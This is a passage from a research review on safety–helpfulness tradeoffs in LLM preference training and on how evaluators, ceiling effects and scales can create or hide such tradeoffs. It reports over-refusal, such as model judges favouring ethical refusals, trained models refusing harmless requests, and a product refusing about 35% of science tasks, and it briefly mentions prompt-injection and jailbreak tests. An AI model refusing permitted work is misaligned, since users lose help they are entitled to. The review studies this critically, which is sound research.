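BFPO, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, also uses a fixed target, but the target depends on which responses are safe. It starts from the more helpful response in each pair and sets how strongly training should favour it over the other:

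- 1 if only the more helpful response is safe
- 0.5 if both are safe
- −0.5 if neither is safe
- −1 if only the less helpful response is safe

A negative target makes the less helpful response more likely. Helpfulness therefore counts in a response's favour only when the response is safe, much like OpenAI's reward that multiplies the two scores. BFPO also draws equal numbers of helpfulness and safety examples for each training step. In a version of the method with slightly different targets, drawing examples at random lowered the share of harmless responses from 92.9% to 88.8% and raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.8% to 15.6%.

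Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, got a very different result when they mixed safety and helpfulness data. They trained a Llama 3 model on prompts from separate safety and helpfulness datasets, sampling 16 responses to each prompt. When some responses were unsafe, they paired the best safe response with the worst unsafe one.

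| Training | Harmless responses | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO, safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| One goal after the other | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| Both goals together | 99.5% | 54.4% |

Training on helpfulness alone again eroded safety, but training on both goals together did not, probably because a response had to be safe to be preferred. Even the pairs meant to improve quality therefore never taught the model that an unsafe response was better. Training on both goals together also left the model much more helpful than training on one after the other, at almost the same level of safety.

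### What the later data teach about safety

Whether safety lasts through later helpfulness training probably depends more on what counts as safe than on whether the model uses tools. Plaut cites studies of search agents that became less safe after training for helpfulness. In those studies, as in the chat studies, safety meant refusing harmful requests. Most of Plaut's own tasks begin with a legitimate request, and the safe course is to check a record or ask a question, which may also help the user.

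The later data also differ. Training on UltraFeedback rewards good answers to general instructions, and a willingness to answer can spread to harmful requests. Plaut's helpfulness data came from the same risky tasks as the safety data. The safety and helpfulness grades of the attempts in these data were almost uncorrelated, so the more helpful attempt was not usually the more dangerous one. Helpfulness training alone slightly raised the average safety grade.

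In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used the same Llama model and two-round method with several preference datasets, which makes their study a useful test. They measured how strongly a model favoured the preferred response in pairs it had not trained on, by subtracting the DPO implicit reward of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. The score is relative to the original model, which therefore scores zero, and is calculated from token probabilities rather than an evaluator's grades.

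The table gives this margin after training on the goal alone, after training on the dataset's other goal alone, and after training on the goal and then on the other. The last column shows the result of applying Plaut's formula to these margins.

| Data and goal | This goal only | Other goal only | This goal, then the other | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 0.93 | −0.36 | 0.71 | 83% |
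| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 0.73 | −0.51 | 0.23 | 59% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 14.07 | 1.32 | 16.93 | 122% |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 4.05 | −0.36 | 3.78 | 94% |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.72 | 78% |

In HH-RLHF, harmlessness again lasted better than helpfulness, but the difference was much smaller than in Plaut's comparison. The HH-RLHF comparison is also fairer, because helpfulness training clearly worked. Measured by the share of pairs on which the model improved, rather than the size of the margin, persistence was 78% for harmlessness and 62% for helpfulness. These results still come from a single model.

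Training on PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness pairs alone made the model favour harmless responses more, and the same training after a harmlessness round raised harmlessness further. In HH-RLHF, helpfulness training alone pushed the harmlessness margin below zero, and after a harmlessness round it reduced the earlier gain. Whether safety survives seems to depend heavily on whether the later data would raise or lower it on their own.

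Formulas for persistence work poorly when training for one goal also improves the other. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training alone produced a larger helpfulness margin (0.76) than helpfulness training did (0.62). This makes the denominator of Plaut's formula negative, so the result is meaningless.

A strong training signal also seems to help a preference last. Verbosity, which has no obvious connection with safety, persisted better than harmlessness did in HH-RLHF, and it started from a margin more than four times as large. Safety might often last well simply because a preference for refusals is easy to learn strongly, in which case any equally simple preference should last just as well.

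Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the second round of training directly reversed the first. They compared the gradients for the two goals, which give the direction in which training moves the weights. Opposite directions would indicate direct conflict, but the gradients were nearly at right angles in every dataset, including HH-RLHF, where performance on both goals declined. They suspect that the weights drift in ways that indirectly affect the earlier goal. They measured only the small matrices that LoRA trains, so the goals could still conflict elsewhere in the model.

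Even two kinds of refusal can interfere with each other. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three models to decline both harmful requests and questions they could not answer. When safety training came first, the models refused harmful requests at high rates, but their general ability and factual accuracy fell substantially. When knowledge training came first, the models learned both kinds of refusal and kept their ability. Son and colleagues think that, in the first case, the tendency to refuse harmful requests spread into a reluctance to answer at all.

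## How evaluators can create or exaggerate the difference

A harmlessness score depends on the test as well as the model, and some tests make safety training look complete soon after it begins. Suppose an early version of a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless requests that resemble them, while a later version refuses 98% and 10%. Both versions score 98% on a test made up only of harmful requests, so the score doesn't show the improvement. On a test with equal numbers of each, which counts refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones as correct, the score rises from 79% to 94%.

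The results also depend on who or what rates the responses. Many of the studies so far used language models as judges, and these seem to rate refusals more highly than users do.

### Users and model judges disagree about refusals

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compares human and AI judgments on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see responses from two models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 of the same response pairs, all from conversations with a single prompt, and used a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled responses to identify refusals. A refusal is ethical if the model declines because the request seems harmful or improper, and technical if it declines because it lacks some ability, such as access to current news.

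The table gives the percentage of wins, losses and ties for each kind of response.

| Response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

Ethical refusals won 8% of the time when users judged the responses, but 31% when GPT-4o did and 27% when Llama did. Pasch calls this moderation bias, a systematic tendency for model judges to reward refusals more than users do.

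The win rates alone overstate the bias, because both judges declared far fewer ties than users did, which raises the win rate of every kind of response. For technical refusals, GPT-4o declared 25 points fewer ties. If those comparisons had split evenly between wins and losses, the win rate would have risen from 16% to about 28%, close to the actual 27%. The same calculation predicts 47% for ordinary answers, where the actual rate was 46%, but only 19% for ethical refusals, where the actual rate was 31%. So roughly half of the rise from 8% to 31% looks like a real preference for ethical refusals. For Llama, the same calculation suggests that about a third of the rise reflects such a preference.

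Pasch's own estimates point the same way after adjusting for the response's length, its similarity to the prompt, and whether the competing response was also a refusal. When users judged the responses, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points and a technical refusal by 20. The reductions were 12 and 20 points when GPT-4o judged, and 23 and 29 when Llama did. Users penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both model judges did the reverse.

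*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, a companion study by Pasch, reports that users penalise refusals, most strongly when the model gives an ethical reason. Pasch suggests that such refusals come across as evasive or moralising. Responses that gave an ethical warning and then answered won 38% of the time, about as often as ordinary answers, so users don't seem to mind caution itself. Both studies use Chatbot Arena and the same classifier, so this one adds little independent evidence.

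### Whether users are the right standard

Someone who asks how to break into a neighbour's email account will probably prefer instructions to a refusal, and the neighbour's preference isn't counted. A judge that always agreed with users would favour the instructions over even a good refusal, so it would be a poor judge of harmlessness. Pasch takes no position on whether users or judges are right, and points out that refusals may protect children or meet a company's legal duties even when users dislike them.

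This defence of the judges works only if the requests were harmful. Pasch's figures pool all ethical refusals, so declining to explain how to kill a Linux process would count the same as declining to help with a burglary. The judges were measuring something users had ignored if their extra wins went to refusals of harmful requests, but rewarding over-refusal if those wins went to refusals of harmless ones. Comparing the evaluators separately on harmful and harmless prompts would show which happened. Until someone does that, the bias is well established, but we don't know whether it is justified.

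### Training and testing with the same taste

Bias matters more when a similar judge also supplies the training signal. Suppose users would rate an answer to a sensitive but harmless question at 0.8 and a refusal at 0.4, while a judge with a strong moderation bias would rate the answer at 0.8 and the refusal at 1.0. If the starting model refuses 20% of the time, training on the judge's scores with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of refusing by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4, which raises the refusal rate to about 65%.

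| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refusals | 20% | 65% |
| Average score from the judge | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Average score from users | 0.72 | 0.54 |

If the same judge then scores the test, the developer sees an improvement even though users are worse off. This apparent improvement would come quickly, because models learn the form of a refusal from few examples.

Pasch warns that such a loop could let models' preferences shape later models' behaviour more than users' preferences do. The study looked only at finished responses, so it doesn't show this happening. It also doesn't establish why judges favour ethical refusals, though Pasch thinks the judges' own safety training is the likely cause. Using one evaluator for training and another for testing, as Plaut did, guards against the biases of a single judge but not against a preference that both share, and even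 models from different companies, such as GPT-4o and Llama, can share one.

Judges also use shortcuts when they rate helpfulness. Pasch cites earlier work in which they favoured longer and more confident responses. A model can easily learn to write longer responses, so the same loop could also quickly raise helpfulness scores without making the responses more helpful. Moderation bias is therefore a reason to distrust a quick gain in harmlessness, but it doesn't by itself imply that helpfulness will appear to improve more slowly.

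### How marking errors flatten a curve

Even a judge without any preference for refusals makes mistakes, and these matter most when failures are rare. Let u be the true share of unsafe responses, s the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks as unsafe. The measured unsafe rate is

s × u + f × (1 − u).

Suppose the judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly marks 2% of safe ones.

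| True unsafe rate | Measured unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% |

Training has cut the model's rate of unsafe responses tenfold twice, but the second cut hardly shows because the measured rate levels off at 2% however safe the model becomes. With the same evaluator error rates, a true rise in helpfulness from 40% to 60% would still show up as a gain of almost 18 points.

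A judge that misses harm creates a plateau at the other end. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 models respond when users ask for help in gaining power or taking it from others. Before relying on a model judge, Martorell and colleagues checked it against people on 60 responses. For 6 of these, most of the annotators who read the response considered it harmful, while the judge considered all 60 harmless. The judge still agreed with the people on 90% of the responses because most were harmless. By its count, every model would have had a perfect record. Martorell and colleagues dropped the harmfulness score, and none of the five other judges they tried was good enough to replace the first one. The annotators also often disagreed with one another about harm, which suggests that the question was hard.

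Refusal was easier to judge. The chosen judge, a DeepSeek model, agreed with the majority of annotators on 88% of the responses. But when Martorell and colleagues had a second judge, GPT-5.4 nano, label 2,880 responses from five of the models, the two judges disagreed on 151. In 133 of these cases, only the DeepSeek judge labeled the response a refusal. The refusal rate was 16.0% according to the DeepSeek judge and 12.0% according to GPT-5.4 nano.

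The main reason seems to be a rule in both judges' instructions, which counted a response as a refusal if it steered the user towards a different goal without helping with the one they had asked about. For example, someone might ask how to take over a colleague's post and get advice on working well with the colleague. The DeepSeek judge applied the rule in cases where GPT-5.4 nano did not. Neither reading is absurd, so applying this one rule more strictly can raise the refusal count by a third.

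Comparisons between conditions depended much less on the choice of judge than the rates did. Martorell and colleagues checked 75 differences in refusal, such as whether a model refuses more often when the user is an AI agent, and 71 had the same direction under both judges. A study that compares two training methods with one judge may therefore rank them correctly even if its absolute rates are wrong. Comparing helpfulness with harmlessness is riskier, because the two scores usually come from different instructions, and an error in one may not appear in the other.

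### Judges that stay silent and refusals that answer

Menezes and colleagues found a fault that no agreement rate would have revealed. To evaluate their small Portuguese model, they used Claude as a judge to score its responses to a set of prompts from 1 to 10. Claude declined to score any response to two of the six safety prompts, and the software averaged the other four without a warning. They found the same gap in all eight of their project's earlier reports that had used the test.

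The missing scores affected every model equally, so they didn't favour any of them. But they shrank an already tiny sample by a third, and the prompts a judge won't score are probably among the most sensitive, which would make the remaining test easier. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of scored responses beside each average.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. Menezes and colleagues cite a study of 400 harmful requests in which changing only those instructions shifted the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. That is larger than many of the training effects researchers hope to measure.

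Another problem is that a single response can both refuse and answer. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, studied models that answer questions about images. Their 900 test questions were harmless, but the images didn't contain enough information to answer them, so the models should have declined. They trained three models with SFT and several preference methods, and tested each with and without an instruction to refuse when the evidence was lacking.

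Before this training, the smallest model refused 13.9% of the questions without the instruction and 40.9% with it. After training with ORPO, it refused 83.9% and 99.1%, but in one of the two conditions, 33.2% of its responses mixed the language of refusal with an attempted answer. SFT produced similar results, with up to 30.8% mixed responses. The judge had to give each response one main label, so a count of refusals would hide the mixture.

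When Suresh and colleagues left out the mixed responses, refusals still rose after training, so the effect was not just an artefact of labelling. In a separate test, the models described all 176 images without refusing, which is evidence against a general habit of refusing. These results come from unanswerable questions, and the share of mixed responses may differ for harmful ones. Miscounting mixed responses is a worse risk with harmful questions, because a model that apologises and then gives the instructions has caused the harm, yet a count based on the apology would record a success.

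### What system cards show near the ceiling

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. *Section 8*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's rates for single requests beside an earlier model's.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 99.27% | 97.84% |
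| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.71% | 0.06% |

The two models would be hard to tell apart on a graph from 0 to 100%, but Mythos Preview gave about three times as many harmful responses as the other model and about a twelfth as many needless refusals.

Nearly all of the drop in harmlessness came from one category, illegal and controlled substances, which Anthropic had only just added to the test. Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time in that category, and Opus 4.6 failed less than 5% of the time. Without that category, the two models would have looked about equally safe. Mythos Preview's average was still almost 98%, so a high average doesn't rule out frequent failures on one topic.

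Later Claude models also score well on average but have weaknesses in specific areas. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias, but some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to single requests at high rates, with some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model. Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, still differed in a new set of longer conversations about elections, where Opus 4.8 gave more failed and borderline responses.

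A low refusal rate on a developer's test may also be a poor guide to the product people use. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the earlier Fable 5, these safeguards could redirect a request to Claude Opus 4.8.

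*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports on outside tests of Fable 5. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, the model refused about 35% of the time after flagging science questions as cybersecurity or biology. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included replacement answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis included the replacement answers in Fable's score. These results don't contradict Anthropic's figures, because the prompts covered different topics. But they show that the same product can look barely restrictive or very restrictive, depending on what the evaluator asks and how it counts refusals.

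### Replacing a saturated test

When almost every model passes a test, developers build a harder one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's earlier standard safety tests as "relatively saturated". It reports results on conversations based on difficult examples from real use, which OpenAI chose because its existing models did not yet respond well to them. OpenAI reports that Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the safety tests, with larger gains where harmful intent emerges only gradually over a conversation. Safety was evidently still improving even though the old tests no longer showed it.

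Replacement tests can also saturate quickly. OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to try to take control of a model, because recent models had saturated them. The newer automated attacks failed 96.23% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.79% of the time against Astra. In a related test, where users try to override the developer's instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks, and OpenAI considers that test saturated as well.

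Choosing cases that earlier models failed biases a test against those models. If two models each fail 5% of all requests, but never the same ones, a test built entirely from the first model's failures would score the first at 0% and the second at 100%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI expected earlier models to do worse on its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training, because attackers had written those prompts to defeat the earlier models. It also warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, and that changes in policies, graders and data make scores from different system cards hard to compare.

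An old test can make safety work look finished. Recent progress can also look larger than it was if it is measured with a new test. Plotting scores from successive system cards as one curve would combine both errors.

### How many prompts it takes

When refusal rates are close to 100%, chance alone can hide large differences. After SFT, the model tested by Menezes and colleagues refused 212 of 218 requests, or 97.2%. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance in which requests were tested, runs from 94.1% to 98.7%, so the true failure rate could be as low as 1.3% or as high as 5.9%. With the 16 prompts the team had used earlier, a score of 15 would have given an interval from about 72% to 99%.

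The number of prompts needed to compare two models grows steeply as failures become rare. If their true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts for each model.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 55 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
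| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |

In every row, one model fails half as often as the other. The formula assumes separate samples, and giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Even then, rare failures provide little information. On 218 prompts, a model that fails 1% of the time has an 11% chance of a perfect score, and one that fails 0.5% of the time has a 34% chance.

The confidence interval also doesn't account for responses that were marked incorrectly. Menezes and colleagues had identified refusals by their phrasing. When they read the six apparent failures, they found that four were refusals worded differently and only one had complied. They corrected the failure rate to 1 in 218, or 0.46%. The interval around the corrected refusal rate runs from 97.4% to 99.9%, which excludes the original 97.2%, so the marking errors had moved the result further than the new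 interval allows for chance.

That check covered only the responses that the phrase list had counted as failures. Any response that apologised and then helped would have been among the 212 apparent successes, so auditors looking for both kinds of error have to read some of those too.

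## How to tell a real tradeoff from a measured one

Even with perfect evaluators, researchers would still have to find out whether making a model safer has to make it less helpful. Suppose every model gets one score for safety and one for helpfulness. Model A beats model B if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. A tradeoff is real for a model if no available model beats it, because raising one score then means lowering the other. The models that nothing beats make up the tradeoff curve, also called a Pareto front. Any other model could improve on one score without getting worse on the other.

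Researchers have to say what counts as available, including model size, data and training methods. A tradeoff may exist for a small model but not for a larger one.

Failed attempts to avoid a tradeoff can't prove that it is real, however many there are, because a single better model would refute it. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes several ways of training a model to be safe in Hausa, none of which made it safe, helpful and fluent at once. That is a fair result about those methods, but the study also concludes that current methods are "doomed to choose between discriminability and fluency", which would need evidence about methods it didn't include.

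The definition of helpfulness can also determine whether a tradeoff appears. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed the preference pairs used in DPO. If the more helpful response was unsafe and the other was safe, it swapped the two, and if both were unsafe, it dropped the pair. The paper compared the resulting 7-billion-parameter model with the SFT model it started from.

| Scored by | Measure | SFT | SafeDPO |
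|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring models | Helpfulness (SFT set to 0, helpfulness-only DPO to 10) | 0 | 4.9 |
| Scoring models | Harmless responses | about 45% | 97% |
| People | Helpful responses | 86.8% | 49.9% |
| People | Safe responses | 43.0% | 94.3% |

SafeDPO beat the SFT model on both safety and helpfulness when models scored the responses, but human annotators' ratings showed it giving up a great deal of helpfulness for safety. Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the instructions they gave the annotators, which were to mark directions for secretly abusing a pet as helpful but harmful, and a response that suggested calming down as harmless but not helpful. In the dataset behind the scoring models, the second kind of response is often labeled both safe and helpful.

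Harmful requests produce a real tradeoff under the annotators' definition, whatever the training method, because no response can both give the instructions and withhold them. Neither definition requires a tradeoff on harmless requests, so those requests are a better test of whether training creates one.

### A downward line through trained agents

Plaut found a strong negative correlation between safety and helpfulness in the trained agents, based on how far each agent's two grades had moved from the original model's. A straight line accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77), and for 75% when the LoRA matrices were larger.

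In the attempts that made up the training data, R² was only 0.01, and some of the agents that produced them did well on both helpfulness and safety. With Qwen 3 32B as the grader, GPT-5.1 averaged 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety. With GPT-5 mini, it averaged 2.48 and 2.19. None of the trained agents matched GPT-5.1 on both.

A simple example shows how a perfect line can appear without a real tradeoff. Suppose an agent either completes a task in a risky way, for typical grades of 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, or asks the user first, for 3 and 2. If it asks on a share q of its tasks, its average grades are

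safety = 1 + 2q, helpfulness = 3 − q.

Training that only changes q will put every agent on a downward line with an R² of 1. But an agent that used its tools to find a safe approach and then finished the task would typically score 3 on both safety and helpfulness, beating every agent on the line.

In Plaut's experiment, training on both goals at once did no better than choosing at random, for each task, between a safety-trained agent and a helpfulness-trained one. At β = 0.05, using the safety-trained agent for 71% of tasks and the helpfulness-trained agent for the rest would give average grades of 2.13 for safety and 1.69 for helpfulness. Joint training gave 2.13 and 1.67.

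Plaut leaves open whether the cause is a limit of DPO, too little data, or a basic conflict between the goals. Too little data is a plausible cause, since joint training used far fewer pairs, though it went through them three times instead of once.

The rule for choosing those pairs may have mattered more. The preferred attempt's average across its two grades had to be at least two points higher than the rejected attempt's, so the rejected attempt could average at most 1. A risky success typically averages 1.5 to 2 and a total refusal 1.5, so joint training would rarely teach an agent that a safe success is better than either. Asking the user averages 2.5, so agents could fit many of the pairs just by learning to ask.

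The starting models may also have been a poor base for DPO. All 19 open models that Plaut tested tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. If they almost never produced the best strategy, DPO was unlikely to teach it. Researchers could test this by training the same small models with SFT on GPT-5.1's best attempts. If the models then did well on both goals, the limit must have come from the original training. If they failed, a lack of ability would become a more likely explanation.

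The low R² in the training data doesn't rule out a real tradeoff for these models, because the data mix attempts by weak and strong agents. Stronger agents tend to do better on both goals, which can hide a tradeoff between the goals within each agent.

Five of the 40 combinations of model and training were exceptions to the line. Averaged over both evaluators, they beat the original model on both grades, though by no more than 0.16 points on either. All five used training on helpfulness alone. The amount of helpfulness lost for each point of safety gained also varied by model. With safety training at β = 0.1, it was 0.49 points for Phi 4 and 0.80 for Llama.

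In one case, a tradeoff appeared with one evaluator but not another. With GPT-5 mini as the grader, training Phi 4 on helpfulness and then on safety raised helpfulness from 2.20 to 2.30 and safety from 1.30 to 2.02. With Qwen 3 32B as the grader, the same procedure raised safety from 1.78 to 2.66 but lowered helpfulness from 2.67 to 1.81. The training pairs also differed, so the evaluator may not be the only cause.

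### "Faster" depends on the scale

Suppose a round of training raises a model's share of harmless responses from 98% to 99.5% and its helpfulness win rate from 50% to 65%. Which goal improved more?

| Scale | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 1.5 | 15 |
| Share of failures removed | 75% | 30% |
| Log-odds | 1.40 | 0.62 |

Helpfulness changed ten times as much as harmlessness in percentage points, but less than half as much in log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a rate p.

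Log-odds are a natural scale for the effect of a reward. Suppose responses either show a behaviour or don't, and the reward model scores those that do higher by a fixed amount, Δr. The exact solution of the RLHF objective then gives

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + Δr / β.

The shift in log-odds doesn't depend on the model's starting rate. A shift of 1.40 raises a rate from 98% to 99.5%, and would raise a rate of 50% to 80%. By this measure, the win rate's rise from 50% to 65% is a smaller response to training than the harmlessness rate's rise from 98% to 99.5%. Percentage points are better for counting how many responses changed, which in this case is 15 more harmless responses and 150 more wins per thousand.

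Even the point where a curve levels off can depend on the scale. If the share of harmless responses rises from 50% to 90% after 100 examples and to 99% after 1,000, the first 100 examples produced 82% of the total gain in percentage points, but only 48% in log-odds.

Psychologists have long had the same problem. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which recall falls between 5 and 20 seconds, and falls further in one condition than in another. The larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition, because recall is only an indirect measure of the information in memory, and the exact relationship between the two is usually unknown. Loftus drew four possible relationships. Under two of them people did forget faster in that condition, under another they forgot at the same rate in both, and under the last they forgot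 more slowly.

Statisticians call such a difference between differences an interaction. Loftus showed that a change of scale that preserves the order of the scores can remove an interaction if the lines on the graph don't cross, whichever factor is on the horizontal axis. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. The paper describes ceiling effects as one symptom of this wider problem, and found that experimental psychologists were still mostly unaware of it 33 years after Loftus's article.

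Comparing the sizes of changes in harmlessness and helpfulness is even harder, because each has its own scale and researchers could stretch one without changing the other. The direction of a change is more reliable evidence. If harmlessness rises while helpfulness falls, the same will be true on any scales that preserve the order of the scores. A score that is exactly flat will also stay flat, though a nearly flat one may not look flat on another scale.

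A claim that a model learns harmlessness faster than helpfulness has to specify the scale used to measure them. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing*, a statistical study of how drugs combine, recommends using log-odds for scores with fixed limits and reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. The same advice would work for harmlessness and helpfulness scores.

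### Starting levels and training budgets

Changing the scale cannot recover differences that a test failed to record. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* shows in simulations that the measured difference between two groups shrinks towards zero as more scores reach the top of the scale. The confidence interval also narrows, so researchers can become more confident in a wrong estimate.

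Harmlessness and helpfulness should start with similar room to improve. Researchers can arrange this by choosing harder prompts for whichever goal is closer to its limit. If they can't, they should report both starting levels so readers can convert the gains to another scale.

The two goals also need equal training budgets. Researchers can match the number of comparisons to measure how much each new label improves the model, or match KL divergence to measure how much the model improves for a given amount of change in its outputs. The results may differ because a model that already refuses occasionally can learn to refuse reliably with little divergence, however many labels the training uses. Equal numbers of comparisons may also be an unfair budget if the paired responses differ much more for one goal than for the other.

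### Separating better judgement from more refusals

Harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes belong in the same test. A pair of measures from signal detection theory can then separate better recognition of harm from a greater readiness to refuse. Let H be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F), c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(98%) is 2.05. A higher d′ means that refusals separate the two kinds of prompt better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

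A model that refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.6. If those rates rise to 98% and 30%, d′ is still 2.6, and the model has become safer and less helpful only because its threshold for refusing has moved. At 98% and 10%, d′ would be 3.3, because the model would be better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, with no loss of safety or helpfulness.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) and *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) both use these measures, and their titles give the main findings. The same approach would suit agents like Plaut's. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), H is how often a model acts when it should, and F is how often it acts when it shouldn't.

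Kim and colleagues tested seven methods on the 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. The last column of the table is calculated from their results. The calculation treats every safe response to a harmful prompt as a refusal, and it adds 0.5 to each refusal count and 1 to each prompt total to avoid infinite values.

| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts | d′ |
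|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% | 1.8 |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe preferred response | 0.4% | 26.5% | 1.9 |
| DPO, harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% | 2.6 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% | 2.8 |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% | 3.0 |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% | 3.2 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% | 4.0 |

SACPO, a stepwise training method, scored higher than Safe RLHF and harmlessness-only DPO on both helpfulness and safety, so neither was on the tradeoff curve. Kim and colleagues call the overall pattern a structural tradeoff, in which SafeDPO achieves strict safety by being more cautious. Its d′ suggests that it also separates harmful from harmless prompts better than the other methods do. In that case, raising its threshold for refusal could reduce over-refusal and still leave it safer than they are.

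This depends heavily on the perfect score, though. A model that responds safely to all 200 harmful prompts could have a true safe-response rate as low as 98.2%, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval. SafeDPO's d′ would then be about 3.2, the same as P-SACPO's. The formula also assumes that the evidence of harm follows a normal curve with equal spread for both kinds of prompt.

### Evaluators that can see an improvement

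Using the same evaluator for training and testing can change which method appears better. In one test, Kim and colleagues used scoring models almost identical to those used to train Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF got the top helpfulness score of 10, while SafeDPO got 1.3. With a different pair of scoring models and three training runs for each method, SafeDPO scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

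A separate evaluator can still have a bias that hides a tradeoff. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favours safe responses even when grading helpfulness. Such a judge would give a higher helpfulness score to a model that had only become more cautious, so safety would seem to improve with no loss of helpfulness. Pasch found that model judges rate ethical refusals more highly than users do, which is consistent with this suspicion.

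The test must also score better responses higher than a bare refusal, or it will miss improvements like the more useful refusals that OpenAI's safe-completion training produced. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests safe completion on sets of dual-use prompts, where a limited answer can be better than either refusing or complying fully.

### More than one point on the curve

Comparing one model from each method can't show whether a new method improves the tradeoff or just strikes a different balance between safety and helpfulness. Researchers need to vary that balance within each method and plot the results.

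Kim and colleagues did this by adding a safety margin to DPO, which pushes safe responses further above unsafe ones. With harmlessness-only DPO, raising the margin from 0 to 10 increased the share of harmless responses from 76.8% to 93.9% and helpfulness from 1.0 to 3.4. The version without a margin was therefore not on the tradeoff curve, and testing only that version would have led to an overestimate of how much helpfulness must be given up for safety. With helpfulness-only DPO, the same change raised the harmless share from 38.6% to 51.6% but lowered helpfulness from 10.0 to 9.2.

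Even a smooth downward curve may lie well below the best available models. MoCAN, another of the tested methods, has a setting that controls how much safety counts. Raising it from 0.5 to 2.0 increased the harmless share from 40.1% to 49.8% and lowered helpfulness from 6.5 to 6.0. But DPO using only pairs with a safe preferred response achieved 50.5% and 9.0, better than every MoCAN model on both goals. The two methods started from different models, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is better, but it does show that the MoCAN curve reflected a limit of that training setup and not of the task.

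A new method should also beat random mixtures of existing models. Choosing randomly between two models for each request can produce any average on the straight line between their scores, as with the two agents above. A model below that line has not improved the tradeoff, even if neither of the two models beats it on both safety and helpfulness.

### Preference vectors as a test case

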